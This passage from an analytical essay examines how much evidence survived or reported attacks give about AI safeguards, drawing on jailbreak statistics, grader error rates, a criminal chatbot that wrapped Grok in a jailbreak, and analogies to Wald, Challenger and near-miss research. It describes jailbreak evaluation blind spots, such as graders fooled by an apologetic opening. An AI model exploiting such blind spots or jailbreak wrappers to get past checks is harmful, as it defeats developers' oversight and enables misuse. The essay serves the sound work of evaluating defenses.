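The Iranian campaign shows that a report can come more than a year after a campaign begins. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under seven fake journalists' names, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. The lack of a report in the first year did not mean that no such campaign was using ChatGPT.

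The Russian operatives also reported selectively. OpenAI found that they had taken credit in their internal reports for events they did not cause. OpenAI could check their claims against outside evidence, but most readers of a company's security announcements can't do the same. A list of bans also can't show what share of campaigns a company catches. A longer list next year could mean that OpenAI had improved its detection or that misuse had grown.

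0DIN runs a bounty program for flaws in AI systems and keeps a catalog of jailbreaks. In June 2026, one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 made the news. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, a post on 0DIN's site, reported that 11 jailbreaks from the catalog had worked on the model on the day of its release. The figures for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 130 and 91. The headlines were therefore a poor guide to how many working jailbreaks existed.

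0DIN has a commercial interest in this message. It offers a scanner that tests models against known jailbreaks, and the post invites readers to download the datasheet and request a trial. Companies have more reason to buy such a scanner if they believe that every new model has flaws missing from news coverage. But Hall also credited Anthropic with a large improvement, and that part of the post is more persuasive because it does less to sell the scanner.

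The figures are also hard to interpret because Hall did not give the size of the catalog or define a working jailbreak. The post does not include the jailbreaks, so readers can't check the count. Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing, so Hall called 11 a minimum, and the fall from 91 to 11 could partly reflect a shorter test. The catalog also consists of known attacks, which developers can train new models to resist. The trend is decent evidence that Anthropic is fixing old vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence about how many others a new attacker would find.

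### With enough users, somebody will report a break

A report of a successful attack can also be weak evidence. Under a strict definition of robustness, one successful attack shows that a safeguard isn't robust, but people often want to know whether it is fair or poor by a looser standard. Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 gets past a fair safeguard, one in 100 gets past a poor one, and somebody reports every success. The table shows the probability of at least one report for each safeguard.

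| Number of attempts | Fair safeguard | Poor safeguard | Likelihood ratio in favor of poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% | 634 |
| 1,000 | 1% | nearly 100% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | nearly 100% | 1.00005 |

A single success in 100 attempts by a small team is strong evidence that a safeguard is poor. But when millions of people use a chatbot and many of them try to get past its filter, someone will almost certainly report success whether the safeguard is good or poor. The headline "Users jailbreak new model" is therefore hardly any reason to think the safeguard is worse than its rivals.

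The existence of a break doesn't distinguish the fair safeguard from the poor one, but reports that included the number of breaks per attempt or the number of attempts before the first break still would. After a million attempts, the fair safeguard should have failed about 10 times and the poor one about 10,000 times. The first break should take about 100,000 attempts on average for the fair safeguard and 100 for the poor one.

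Reports also accumulate faster for popular products. If one chatbot has a hundred times as many users as another, its safeguard can be ten times better and it can still appear in ten times as many stories about jailbreaks. Someone comparing the two by press coverage would then choose the one with the weaker safeguard.

### Remedies

One remedy is for the owner to announce each test in advance, including who will attack, for how long, and when the result will be published. This makes it harder to pick a favorable result afterwards. Customers will also know that a test was due, so an owner who says nothing can no longer pretend it never happened. Milgrom's reasoning then applies again, and customers can take silence as a sign that the result was bad.

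The owner could still cheat by trying 20 attacks in private and then announcing a public test of one that failed. If that attack fails again, the likelihood ratio is back to 1.14. It is therefore better if an outsider chooses the attack or the attacker can adapt during the test. Compliance doesn't have to be perfect. If a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the owner rehearsed this way, the ratio is still about 7.2.

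If owners published all results, readers wouldn't have to guess how many attacks there were. Owners who can't publish everything could at least state the number of attacks and the rule they used to choose what to report. Readers who know the rule can correct for it by asking how probable the result was, given that it was selected. *Selective inference with a randomized response* (2015) applies this method to the file-drawer problem. *Time to adjust* distinguishes selection that is evident in a published paper from selection that isn't. Readers have the information to adjust only for the first kind.

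Outsiders have little reason to trust a promise to publish everything if they can't check it. Legal penalties for breaking the promise could help. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modeled companies that risk lawsuits if they fail to disclose unfavorable information. In their model, companies facing this threat announce good news less often, because silence becomes a good sign. They argue that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors. A similar rule for AI safeguards would need to define which breaks companies must report, or they would put their effort into classifying breaks as minor.

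Even a complete record can mislead if one success by a specialist is hard to notice among thousands of weak attacks. Results are more useful when the safeguard's owner lists them separately by type of attacker and amount of effort.

Independent testers who are free to publish guard against selective reporting better than either of the other remedies, because the safeguard's owner no longer controls which results readers see. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, includes models that withstood attack as well as those that failed. A tester who publishes only successful attacks introduces the opposite bias, making safeguards look weaker than they are.

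The freedom to publish also matters after a company says it has fixed a flaw. In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, a security researcher is reported as saying that a jailbreak Anthropic had marked "resolved" still worked months later. The account is secondhand and gives only the researcher's side, but a permanent secrecy agreement would have prevented the researcher from disputing the label.

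Developers can still decide which models independent testers see before release. If developers and testers agreed on access to a whole series of models before anyone knew how well each would perform, developers would find it much harder to leave testers out when a bad result seemed likely.

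## Successful attacks that nobody noticed

Even an honest owner who publishes every test result will report a survived attack if the attack succeeded and nobody noticed. The calculations so far have treated every recorded survival as real, but a weak safeguard can fail and still produce a record of survival.

Let f be the share of successful attacks that everyone misses. A robust safeguard still always produces a record of survival. A weak one produces the same record if the attack fails, which has probability 1 − b, or if it succeeds and nobody notices, which has probability bf. The likelihood ratio of a recorded survival is therefore:

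$$\frac{P(\text{recorded as held} \mid \text{robust})}{P(\text{recorded as held} \mid \text{weak})} = \frac{1}{1-b+bf}$$

| Share of successes missed (f) | Ratio if b = 0.9 | Ratio if b = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 23.6% | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Timm and colleagues checked FAR.AI's automated graders against human labels and found that the graders missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. That rate is for single responses, so it serves here only as an illustration. With b at 0.9, a 23.6% miss rate means that the doubter who starts at 5% confidence ends at about 14% instead of 34.5%.

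Missed successes weaken the evidence most when the attacker is excellent. If 23.6% of successes are missed, raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the ratio only from 3.2 to 4.1, compared with 10 to 100 if none are missed. The ratio cannot exceed 1/f, about 4.2 here, however skilled the attacker is. A company that already employs a very good attacker may therefore learn more by getting better at detecting successes than by hiring a better attacker.

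An attacker who succeeds several times gives the graders several chances to notice. If each success had an independent 23.6% chance of going unnoticed, the graders would miss three in a row only 1.3% of the time. But a grader that misses one success will often miss similar ones for the same reason, so the true figure is probably higher.

### Why graders miss successes

Testers who send thousands of requests to a model can't read all the answers, so they usually have another AI model grade them. The grader may have its own safety training and refuse to grade harmful answers, which are the ones the testers need to find.

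*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports attacks on two older open models protected by seven kinds of safeguard. The grader refused to score 240 of the 8,003 responses (3%), and these refusals were concentrated where attacks had succeeded. A second grader from a different developer scored all 240 and judged 167 to be successful attacks. Under the most effective attack, about a tenth of all successes were among the responses the first grader refused to score. Counting each refusal as a failed attack would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defenses.

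One of the two researchers also labeled 618 responses without seeing the grader's labels. Judged against the researcher's labels, the grader caught only 69% of the successful attacks. Most of these responses were difficult for the grader to judge, so it probably missed a smaller share of attacks among ordinary responses. Replacing the grader's labels with the researcher's raised the measured success rates by at most six percentage points.

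The best safeguard in the study, a separate model that screens requests and answers, cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, a drop too large for any plausible amount of grading error to explain. But most of the other safeguards differed from one another by only a few percentage points, so grading errors could easily have changed their order.

The choice of grader can matter much more than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 answers, about 45% of which people had judged harmful. One grader was an existing classifier trained for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose chat models given short instructions. The last column of the table shows how much a recorded survival would raise confidence with each grader if b were 0.9.

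| Grader | Harmful answers missed | Answers flagged as harmful | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 53% | 8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 36% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 3% | 1.06 |

Depending on the grader, the same set of answers could give an attack success rate of 53% or 3%. With the grader that gives 3%, a recorded survival provides almost no evidence that the safeguard works, even though the attack was strong.

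A tester who checks only the answers that the grader flags could easily overlook the problem. When Qwen2.5-7B flagged an answer as harmful, it was right 94% of the time, so it would seem excellent on a quick check. Nearly all its errors were among the answers it did not flag, which a busy tester has least reason to reread.

Gao did not tune the instructions for the chat models or test any of the large commercial ones, so the worst rows may be a poor guide to the best current graders. FAR.AI's graders used a newer commercial model and three separate checks, and still missed nearly a quarter of successful attacks.

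Some graders also seem to respond more to an answer's tone than to its content. Gao added harmless text around harmful answers without changing the harmful part. The three chat models reversed their verdicts on 57% to 100% of the answers they had previously caught, while the classifier did so on 3.4%. An opening sentence of refusal was often enough, and in two cases it also misled a human checker. If a model apologizes and then answers the question anyway, a grader of this kind will probably record that the safeguard survived the attack.

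### Jailbreaks that produce nothing useful

Graders also make the opposite mistake and report a success when the attack got nothing of value. FAR.AI's graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts, so 1,000 failures would produce about 23 apparent jailbreaks. A reported break is therefore not conclusive. If b is 0.9 and graders have FAR.AI's two error rates, someone who was 95% sure that a safeguard was robust should still be about 39% sure after one reported break.

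False alarms are easier to correct than missed successes. Someone can find the false alarms by reading the 23 flagged answers, but finding a missed success may mean reading thousands of answers that nobody flagged.

Empty jailbreaks, in which a model agrees to help but gives a poor answer, were a serious problem in early research. Souly and colleagues found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that the automated graders of the time greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. They also found that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable, which could lead to these poor answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six graders, counts partial successes as successes, though a stricter team could reasonably exclude them.

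Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of answers it flags that are actually harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the grader missed. For Phi-3.5-mini, it would lower the reported 36% to 29%, even further from the true 45%. Dividing that 29% by the share of harmful answers the grader catches, 65%, raises the estimate to 45%. The full correction is this accurate only on answers similar to those used to measure the grader.

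*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gave developers some reason to hope that most successful attacks are of little use to attackers. It measured how much jailbreaks reduced models' accuracy on questions with checkable answers. One method reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%. Other methods reduced accuracy much less, and more capable models did not have smaller losses.

More recent evidence from Anthropic, however, suggests that the most capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason for as long as possible, and about 2% under the strongest attack.

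The two studies used different attacks and models, which may explain why they disagree. Most of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study came from experienced red-teamers. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions with each jailbreak and reported the best result. A determined attacker would also look for the best way to ask, so the Anthropic study is the better guide to what one could get from a recent model.

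Jailbreaks still make models less capable at some kinds of work. The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task that a model carried out as an agent. Choosing the right answer from a list is also easier than writing instructions that someone could follow. Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. As models improve, there is less reason to record an apparent break as a survived attack on the grounds that the answer was probably useless.

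### Successes that attackers hide

Testers at least want to know whether an attack succeeded. Criminals who hide a working attack from the developer may still openly sell what it gives them.

Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to criminals, is an example. According to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026), it appears in Google's search results and publicly lists prices from $12.99 a month for unrestricted answers. The security company ThreatDown examined the site's code and found that the service rented its main model from xAI, the maker of Grok, and added a jailbreak to each request, although its operators had advertised it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API."

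The operators therefore publicized the product but denied the break. Admitting it would also have revealed to customers that they were paying for a model anyone can use. A person who judged Grok's safeguards by counting the jailbreaks that attackers announce would have missed this one.

The evidence for the link to Grok is fairly good. The code lists Grok as the main engine, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4 when asked. The code is stronger evidence, since operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like. The operators also claimed more than 2,300 active users, but nobody has verified that figure.

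ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* points out that each of the service's suppliers sees only its own part. The payment company, for example, sees a cryptocurrency payment but not what the customer bought. xAI was better placed to notice, because the requests went through its model, but neither account establishes whether it did. The share of successful attacks that a developer misses depends largely on how well it monitors its own traffic. Outsiders have to rely on what the developer tells them or on somebody analyzing a site like this one.

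### Wald's method for missing aircraft

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem for the US military. Analysts wanted to know which parts of an aircraft were most vulnerable to enemy fire, but they could examine only the aircraft that came back.

Suppose 100 planes each take one hit. The engines and the fuselage are equally large targets, so about 50 hits should land on each. Seventy planes return, 45 with a hole in the fuselage and 25 with a hole in an engine.

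| Part hit | Expected hits | Seen on returning planes | Planes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuselage | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Engines | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The engines need armor more than the fuselage does, because half of the planes hit in an engine never returned, compared with a tenth of those hit in the fuselage. Somebody who counted only the holes in the planes that returned would put more armor on the fuselage instead.

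Wald's method covered planes with several hits, but it followed the same reasoning. It required the damage on the survivors, the number of planes that failed to return, and an assumption about where the hits had landed. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If gunners had aimed at the fuselage and hit it 70 times out of 100, the same holes would imply that 25 of 70 planes hit in the fuselage were lost, compared with 5 of 30 hit in an engine, which would make the fuselage the more vulnerable part.

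A filter's log of blocked requests leaves out the attacks that got through, just as the collection of returning planes left out those that were shot down. Suppose attackers try two kinds of attack 1,000 times each, and the log contains 950 of the first kind and 400 of the second. A developer who studied only the log would conclude that the first kind was the bigger threat, although only 50 of those attacks got through, compared with 600 of the second kind.

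Developers seldom know how many attacks of each kind people tried, so they can't find the number of missed successes by subtraction. But they can plant known successes and use them to estimate the share that their graders miss. If a developer mixes 50 known harmful answers into a grader's normal work and the grader flags 38, then f is about 24%. This estimate applies only to successes like the planted ones, and a new kind of attack may be much harder to spot.

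A long clean record can mislead in the same way if somebody picks the safeguard because of its record. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is hardly evidence for the diet, since he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, it would have been good evidence. Similarly, the clean records of ten old safeguards are good evidence only if someone chose the safeguards before knowing how they would do.

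### The firing squad

Wald could count the missing planes. Philosophers have debated a more extreme case, in which a failure would remove the person who keeps the record.

A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen. They all fire, and she finds that she is still alive. Suppose such a squad would miss by accident one time in a million, but would certainly miss if it meant to. For a bystander, her survival favors a deliberate miss over an accidental one by a ratio of a million to one.

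Elliott Sober at first argued that the prisoner could not reason as the bystander does. She could never have observed her own death, so in his view she had to take her survival as given. If she is alive, she is certain to observe this, whether or not the squad meant to miss. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she learns nothing about the squad's intentions.

This conclusion is hard to accept. Before the shots, the prisoner could sensibly have thought, "If I am alive in a minute, they meant to miss." It would be strange for her to abandon that plan just because she is alive. Also, if the bystander told her everything he saw, they would agree on all the facts about the squad, yet their likelihood ratios would differ by a factor of a million.

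Her survival is the surprising fact that needs an explanation, so it is a mistake to treat it as background knowledge. She could make an observation only if she survived, but it doesn't follow that she was bound to survive.

Sober later accepted that the prisoner can treat her survival as evidence, because she was alive before the shooting and can ask how likely she was to live through it. He still rejected a similar argument about why the physical constants permit life, because nobody was alive before the constants had their values.

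### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) raised a similar worry about the survival of humanity. People estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions from how often these have happened, but nobody could find a past catastrophe that wiped out all life, because nobody would be here to find it. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that estimates from the historical record are systematically too low for such catastrophes, and they called the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow".

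Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had made the related argument that Earth's long survival does not show that such catastrophes are rare. They instead used the ages of planets to estimate that these catastrophes happen at most once in a billion years.

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, examines an example from the 2010 paper in which each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Life survives a period with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55. Of the periods that life survives, only 0.05/0.55, or one in 11, include an eruption. Survivors would therefore see an eruption rate 5.5 times lower than the true rate.

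The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas argues that it shows only what survivors would probably see if the true rate were one in two. Survivors need to estimate the rate from what they have seen, and a rate of one in two would make their long survival very unlikely.

We can calculate the two effects separately. Suppose life has survived 11 periods, one of which had an eruption, and compare a true eruption rate of one in 11 periods with a true rate of one in two.

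- Surviving all 11 periods favors the lower rate by a ratio of about 281.
- Given that life survived, seeing one eruption and not zero favors the higher rate by a ratio of about 3.9.
- Together, the evidence favors the lower rate by 281/3.9, or about 72.

Someone who flipped a coin 11 times and got one head would also have a ratio of about 72 in favor of a one-in-11 chance of heads over a one-in-two chance. The possibility of extinction doesn't change the result. Thomas thinks people who believe in the anthropic shadow have concentrated on the second effect and neglected the first.

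Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth, and Jack, who lives on Earth. Both know the full history of eruptions, and Jill can clearly use it to estimate the risk. The only thing Jack knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change Jack's estimate.

People still disagree about how to reason about their own place among all observers. In the comments on Rose's post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Lukas Finnveden considered two planets that both face a catastrophe risk of either 50% or 10%, with equal starting probabilities. After one survived period, an ordinary update lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 35.7%. If observers instead reason as though they were randomly chosen from everyone who ever lives, it falls only to 38.5%. That difference would be a small anthropic shadow at most,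 and Finnveden doubted that the assumption behind it was reasonable.

The puzzle rarely arises for safeguards, because most failures leave plenty of people alive to discover them. If somebody gets past a chatbot's filter, the developer can check its logs, and victims and police can investigate any harm. The puzzle would arise only for a safeguard against something that could kill everyone. If Thomas is right, surviving a real attack on such a safeguard would count in full, with a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − b), because nobody could live through its failure and mistakenly record that it had held. People can make that mistake for years with an ordinary filter.

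## How the attack failed, and when surviving it should lower confidence

Even if the record is right and the attack did fail, how it failed can turn mildly good news about a safeguard into very bad news.

Many systems put several safeguards in sequence, as developers of AI models do with their filters, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose a system has four such layers, and each stops a given attack with probability 0.9 if engineers built the system well, or 0.5 if they built it poorly. Assume for now that the layers are independent, so an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

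An attack gets through all four layers with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 if the build is good and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 if it is poor. The system therefore stops the attack with probability 0.9999 if the build is good and 0.9375 if it is poor. Learning that the system stopped the attack multiplies the odds that the build is good by 0.9999/0.9375, or about 1.07, which would raise confidence in the build from 50% to 51.6%.

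Now suppose a fuller account shows that the attack passed three layers before the fourth stopped it. The probability of this is 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 for the good build and 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.0625 for the poor one. This result is about 69 times as likely with the poor build, so the same person's confidence in the good build falls to 1.4%.

| Where the attack ended | Probability if well built | Probability if poorly built | Favors | Confidence in the build, starting from 50% |
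|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.9 | 0.5 | good build by 1.8 | 64% |
| Second layer | 0.09 | 0.25 | poor build by 2.8 | 26% |
| Third layer | 0.009 | 0.125 | poor build by 14 | 7% |
| Fourth layer | 0.0009 | 0.0625 | poor build by 69 | 1.4% |
| Got through | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | poor build by 625 | 0.2% |

The short report that "the system stopped the attack" is mildly reassuring only because a well-built system usually stops an attack at the first layer. If the owner would have mentioned a stop at the first layer but didn't, the attack must have ended at one of the other three. That favors the poor build by a factor of 4.4, so the same report should then worry readers.

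If an attack is stopped only at the fourth layer, the next attack should also seem more likely to succeed. Someone who gave the good build a 50% chance should have put an attack's chance of success at about 3.1% before this one, and should put it at 6.2% afterwards, even though the system survived. If the attacker can reuse the route past the first three layers, only the fourth can stop the next attack, and the chance of success is about 49% until the owner closes the route.

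### When the layers are not independent

Real layers often share weaknesses. Three filters trained on the same examples may all miss the same unusual request. In the extreme case, where the first three layers always hold or fail together, an attack reaches the fourth layer and stops there with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in a good build and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in a poor one. The ratio in favor of the poor build drops from 69 to 2.8. Even a little dependence causes most of this drop. If the three layers hold or fail together against only a fifth of attacks, and act independently against the rest, the ratio falls to 5.3.

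This should not reassure the owner much, because a shared weakness is itself a serious fault. Suppose the owner is certain that each layer stops 90% of attacks and thinks there is only a 5% chance that the first three share a weakness that makes them fail together. An attack passes all three with probability 0.001 if they are independent and 0.1 if they share the weakness. Seeing one attack do so raises the owner's probability of a shared weakness from 5% to 84%. The chance that the next attack gets through every layer rises from about one in 1,700 to one in 120.

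An unusually able attacker can also get past several layers even when the layers share no flaw. Suppose each layer stops such an attacker with probability 0.5 in a good build and 0.1 in a poor one. An attack that is stopped at the fourth layer is then only 1.17 times as likely in the poor build as in the good one, so it is almost no evidence of how well the engineers did their work. To interpret a deep intrusion, people need to know how able the attacker was as well as how far the attack got.

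### Four reasons an attack fails

An attack on a safeguard can fail because the safeguard worked as designed, because another barrier worked, because the attacker made a mistake, or because of luck. The table applies the figures from the four-layer example to one safeguard that stops an attack with probability 0.9 if well built and 0.5 if poorly built.

| Why the attack failed | What it shows about this safeguard | Likely to help next time? |
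|---|---|---|
| The safeguard worked as designed | favors good build by 1.8 | yes, against similar attacks |
| Another barrier worked after this one failed | favors poor build by 5 | yes, if that barrier stays in place |
| The attacker made a mistake before reaching the safeguard | nothing | only if the next attacker makes it too |
| Luck intervened after the safeguard failed | favors poor build by 5 | no |

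The main question in judging the safeguard is whether the attack got past it. Whatever stopped the attack afterwards doesn't affect that judgment, but it matters a great deal for predicting harm. A second barrier will normally still be there for the next attack, but defenders can't rely on a clumsy attacker or luck.

The attempted bombing of an airliner in 2009 shows how easily people can credit the wrong thing when an attack fails. On Christmas Day, a passenger flying from Amsterdam to Detroit tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear. The device burned but did not explode, and passengers and crew put out the fire and restrained him. Two days later Janet Napolitano, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, said in a television interview that "the system worked". The next day she said it had not worked in this case.

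Several safeguards had failed before the passenger lit the device. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before, but he still had a US visa and was not on the no-fly list. Airport screening then missed the explosives. The plane stayed in the air because the bomb was faulty, through either the bomber's mistake or luck, and because people on board then acted quickly.

Napolitano had been talking largely about what happened after the attempt, when the crew responded well and officials alerted other flights. Her remark described that response fairly, but it was wrong about the safeguards meant to keep bombs off planes, which were what most travelers wanted to know about.

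Screening may deserve some credit for the faulty bomb. Checkpoints make it hard to carry a large or metallic device, so bombers have to use small, concealable ones that may be less reliable. That would make it harder to separate a safeguard that worked from an attacker who erred. How much credit screening deserves depends on how much more often concealable devices fail than other bombs do. If half of them fail, compared with a tenth of other bombs, a bomber who got on board would still have a 50% chance of success.

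### Damage that officials read as a safety margin

Engineers face the same problem when equipment survives with damage. In January 1986, a seal failed in one of the space shuttle Challenger's solid-fuel rocket boosters, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, examined how officials had interpreted damage on earlier flights.

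Rubber O-rings sealed the booster joints. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them. On one flight, the erosion had gone a third of the way to the ring's center. Because an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut all the way to the center, officials concluded that the rings had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman, a physicist who served on the commission, thought this reversed the meaning of a safety factor. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load in case traffic is heavier or materials are flawed. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers of the O-rings had not meant them to erode, so any erosion showed that something was happening that the designers did not understand.

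Likelihoods lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a sound seal erodes on 1% of flights and an unsound one on 30%, and that 1% of flights with an unsound seal end in disaster. A shuttle's safe return, considered alone, favors the sound seal by a factor of 1.01. A safe return with an eroded seal favors the unsound seal by a factor of about 29. Officials who cited the safe return as evidence ignored the erosion, which was much stronger evidence that the seal was unsound.

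Feynman compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. If a player knows that one of six chambers holds a bullet, his risk on the second shot is still one in six if he spins the cylinder again, but it rises to one in five if he doesn't. Similarly, a safeguard that each attack wears down is more likely to fail the next one. An empty click gives a player reason to feel safer only if he doubts that the gun is loaded, and even then the click is only 1.2 times as likely with an empty gun as with a loaded one.

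Near misses were also evidence in an old disagreement at NASA about the chance of losing a shuttle. Estimates ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. A string of successful flights could not refute the managers' figure. But Feynman pointed out that if the risk was much higher than the managers claimed, a reasonable number of flights would also produce troubles and near failures, and NASA had seen such warnings.

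The definition of survival can also be loosened. The US aviation regulator (FAA) counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. When blades in the shuttle's main engines cracked, some people at NASA proposed counting only a complete fracture, and under that definition no engine had failed. NASA had also adopted a rule that two sample engines must run without failure for twice the time it would certify. For some of the blades, it set a limit of 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks in one engine after that same running time. Some later tests produced cracks after 1,150 seconds.

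### When a near miss does show a margin

A close call can be evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose a burglar drills into a safe for 20 minutes before the guards arrive, and gets 10 millimeters into a 30-millimeter steel plate. The makers expected burglars to drill, chose the plate's thickness for that reason, and know how fast a drill cuts this steel. The damage is good evidence that the safe would have held for about an hour against that drill.

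The O-rings had also eroded a third of the way to failure. The difference is in what people knew about how much damage to expect next time. Suppose that erosion depth varies from flight to flight around a typical value of one third of the way to the center, and that it follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the depth follows a bell curve. If about two thirds of flights come within a factor of 1.2 of the typical depth, the chance of erosion reaching the center is around one in a billion. If they come only within a factor of two, the chance is about one in 18. The margin is three in both cases, so one measurement of the damage is not enough to distinguish them.

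NASA had a mathematical model that predicted the erosion, but its makers had fitted it to data without fully understanding the physics. Some data points were twice the predicted value and others were half. Feynman thought this scatter alone made erosion twice as deep as predicted quite possible. The strength of the gas stream was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes that formed in the putty. Depth of erosion was an incomplete measure of how close a ring had come to failing, since gas had sometimes blown past rings that were only partly eroded or not eroded at all.

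Feynman wrote that the claim of a safety margin for cracked turbine blades "may in fact be true". Cracks take time to grow, so if inspectors replace every cracked blade between missions, a new crack might never have time to become a fracture. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken off. But he asked how well anyone knew that cracks always grow slowly enough.

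The FAA was then considering rules that would let engineers count this growth time as a margin, but only if they did a careful analysis that used known models, stayed within the range of past experience and covered only thoroughly tested materials. Feynman found that the shuttle engine met none of these conditions.

Similar conditions apply to a survived attack. The owner can interpret a partial intrusion as a margin only if they know what stopped the attack, how much more it would have taken to get through, and how much attacks of this kind vary. They must also expect the next attack to resemble the last one. This condition is often the hardest to meet because attackers adapt. If the next burglar brings a better drill, the remaining 20 millimeters of steel will provide much less protection.

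### How people react to near misses

Experiments suggest that people often respond to near misses as the shuttle officials did. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss that avoided failure only by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but gave significantly different ratings after a failure. So even NASA staff, whose organization had painful experience of near misses, judged decisions largely by how they turned out.

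In a second set of studies, the researchers looked at the choices people made while running a simulated mission in which a vehicle's wheels could be damaged. Dillon and Tinsley's published materials show that in one experiment, participants received data about failures, and only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with the near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

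Some of this reasoning could in principle be sound. If nobody knows how often a close call turns into a disaster, each harmless one is a little evidence that they seldom do. If the rate could be either one in two or one in 100, a single harmless close call favors the lower rate by a factor of 0.99/0.5, or about 2. But anyone who had thought close calls were rare should also now expect more of them, and a person who ignores this second effect will become too confident.

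Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation and found that it did not fit well. People felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore record the same risk figure as before and still approve a more dangerous plan, which makes the mistake hard to spot in a written risk assessment.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, also found that people were less willing to protect themselves from hurricanes after learning of earlier near misses. In one experiment, described in ASIS's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 MBA students and other people with an interest in risk imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and had to decide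 whether to buy flood insurance. One group heard nothing about near misses, another heard of one the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Hearing of near misses made people less likely to buy insurance, even though a storm that turned away by chance gives an owner no reason to expect the next one to do so.

How people see a near miss can affect how much risk they take afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this and encouraged precautions. The study used decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and its participants had varying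 amounts of real expertise.

The researchers call these two readings "resilient" and "vulnerable". In Dillon and Tinsley (2015), *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, people who heard of a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than those who heard nothing or heard of a near miss with noticeable bad effects. Hearing of the harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which partly explained their choices, but did not change their basic willingness to take risks.

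An owner announcing a survived attack has the same choice of wording. "Our fourth layer stopped the attack" and "the attack got past three of our four layers" state the same facts, but these experiments suggest that the first version would leave customers less careful. If the first layer had stopped the attack, though, a reassuring description would give customers a more accurate impression than a gloomy one.

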